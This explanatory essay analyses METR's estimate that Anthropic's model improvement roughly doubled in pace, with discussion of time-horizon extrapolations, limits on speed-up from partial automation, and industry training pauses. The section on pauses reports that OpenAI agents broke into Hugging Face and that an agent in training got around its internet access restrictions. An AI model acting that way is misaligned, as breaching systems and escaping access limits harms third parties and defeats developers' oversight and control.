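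METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results.

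| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If so, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. Growth rates for frontier models imply that computation and software each contributed roughly half of the earlier progress. If computation still contributes as much as before, software's contribution has to triple for the total to double. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

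There are three reasons to expect the true figure to be lower. The index covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, the kind on which AI improves most readily. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine news report, mentions METR's concern that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a calculation without the newest of these gave about 1.7.

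Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Even so, METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions.

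Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported far larger gains, estimating on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate deserves little trust, because the developers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower. In May, METR (2026) had similarly concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small.

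The 12-fold estimate could still fit with a doubling of the pace. If research effort follows the Cobb–Douglas formula and computation has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, making people 12 times as productive multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The match may be a coincidence, but the calculation illustrates how a large gain in labour productivity can produce a modest gain in progress.

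METR's estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it does not show whether the pace is still rising, as an intelligence explosion would require. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, like the one Cunningham and colleagues estimated, can also double the pace. Telling the two cases apart will take more years of data, or a faster rise than anyone has measured.

The measured rise has already surprised some experts. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

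### Longer tasks and open-ended research

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its test contains too few tasks that long. This limits the measure's use for research, where a project can take months. Any forecast has to extrapolate, and small differences in the assumed doubling time change the result greatly. The table extrapolates from 16 hours in March 2026 to June 2028, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

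| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the earlier trend) | 6 weeks of work |
| 4 months | 10 months of work |
| 3 months (the trend since 2024) | 4 years of work |

Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent trend to suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call this kind of extrapolation tentative. If a model succeeds only half the time, someone must also check whether it has failed, which is easy when the task has an automatic test, but few research projects have one.

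Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in software, where AI is much better at carrying out a plan than at deciding what is worth doing.

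Ramez Naam had argued years earlier that designing better minds would be too hard for a runaway intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although the company's models kept improving on benchmarks. METR's finding at Anthropic points the other way, but it concerns a different company and measures the models' abilities instead of how well they do research. Both could be right if AI speeds up the kind of engineering that raises benchmark scores but does little for other research.

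Scientists' use of AI supports that reading. Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, in all fields of science. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report, data analysis made up 34 per cent of the sessions in Claude's general-purpose apps but takes 28 per cent of researchers' working time. Writing made up 32 per cent of sessions but takes 16 per cent of working time. Collecting data made up 12 per cent of sessions but takes 29 per cent of working time, and coming up with ideas made up 4 per cent of sessions but takes 7 per cent of working time.

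### The tasks that people still do

Brooks's arithmetic about accidental work applies to AI research too. Automating 80 per cent of the work makes research at most five times as fast, even if AI does its share instantly. If AI does that share ten times as fast as people, research becomes about 3.6 times as fast.

By the same calculation, research at Anthropic would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads took no time at all. The rest of METR's doubling presumably comes from people doing the other 74 per cent faster with AI's help. According to The Indian Express, METR concluded from its interviews that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. For the employees' 12-fold estimate to be true of whole projects, AI would have to cut the time those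 projects take by about 92 per cent.

Increases in code output also need careful interpretation. Suppose researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, and each piece of code requires its share of the other work. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much code. If a laboratory's code output has more than doubled, much of it is probably for things that were not worth the effort before. This argument comes from the discussion of a 2026 analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, as does the point that testing more product ideas may turn up good ones only about as often as before.

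The limit on the overall speed-up rises steeply as the last tasks are automated. It is 5 times at 80 per cent automation, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. Slow progress while people still do a tenth of the work is therefore poor evidence about what would happen if AI did everything. The last tasks are also likely to be the hardest to automate, and automating labour would not shorten the time spent waiting for computation, such as an experiment that takes a week to run.

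METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent faster progress at Anthropic. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or how closely, METR looked at review, experiments or the choice of research questions.

### Pauses in training

Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models because an agent in training got around its internet access restrictions.

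Dario Amodei called that month for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had argued in June that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It did not think one company should stop alone, because a competitor would take the lead.

The growth equations have no term for any of this. In them, a laboratory puts each improved system to work as soon as it can, whatever the system has done. A laboratory also loses more progress to a pause as research gets faster. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, software takes 4.5 months to double at the start, so a two-week pause loses about a tenth of a doubling. By the end, software doubles every two weeks, and the same pause loses a full doubling.
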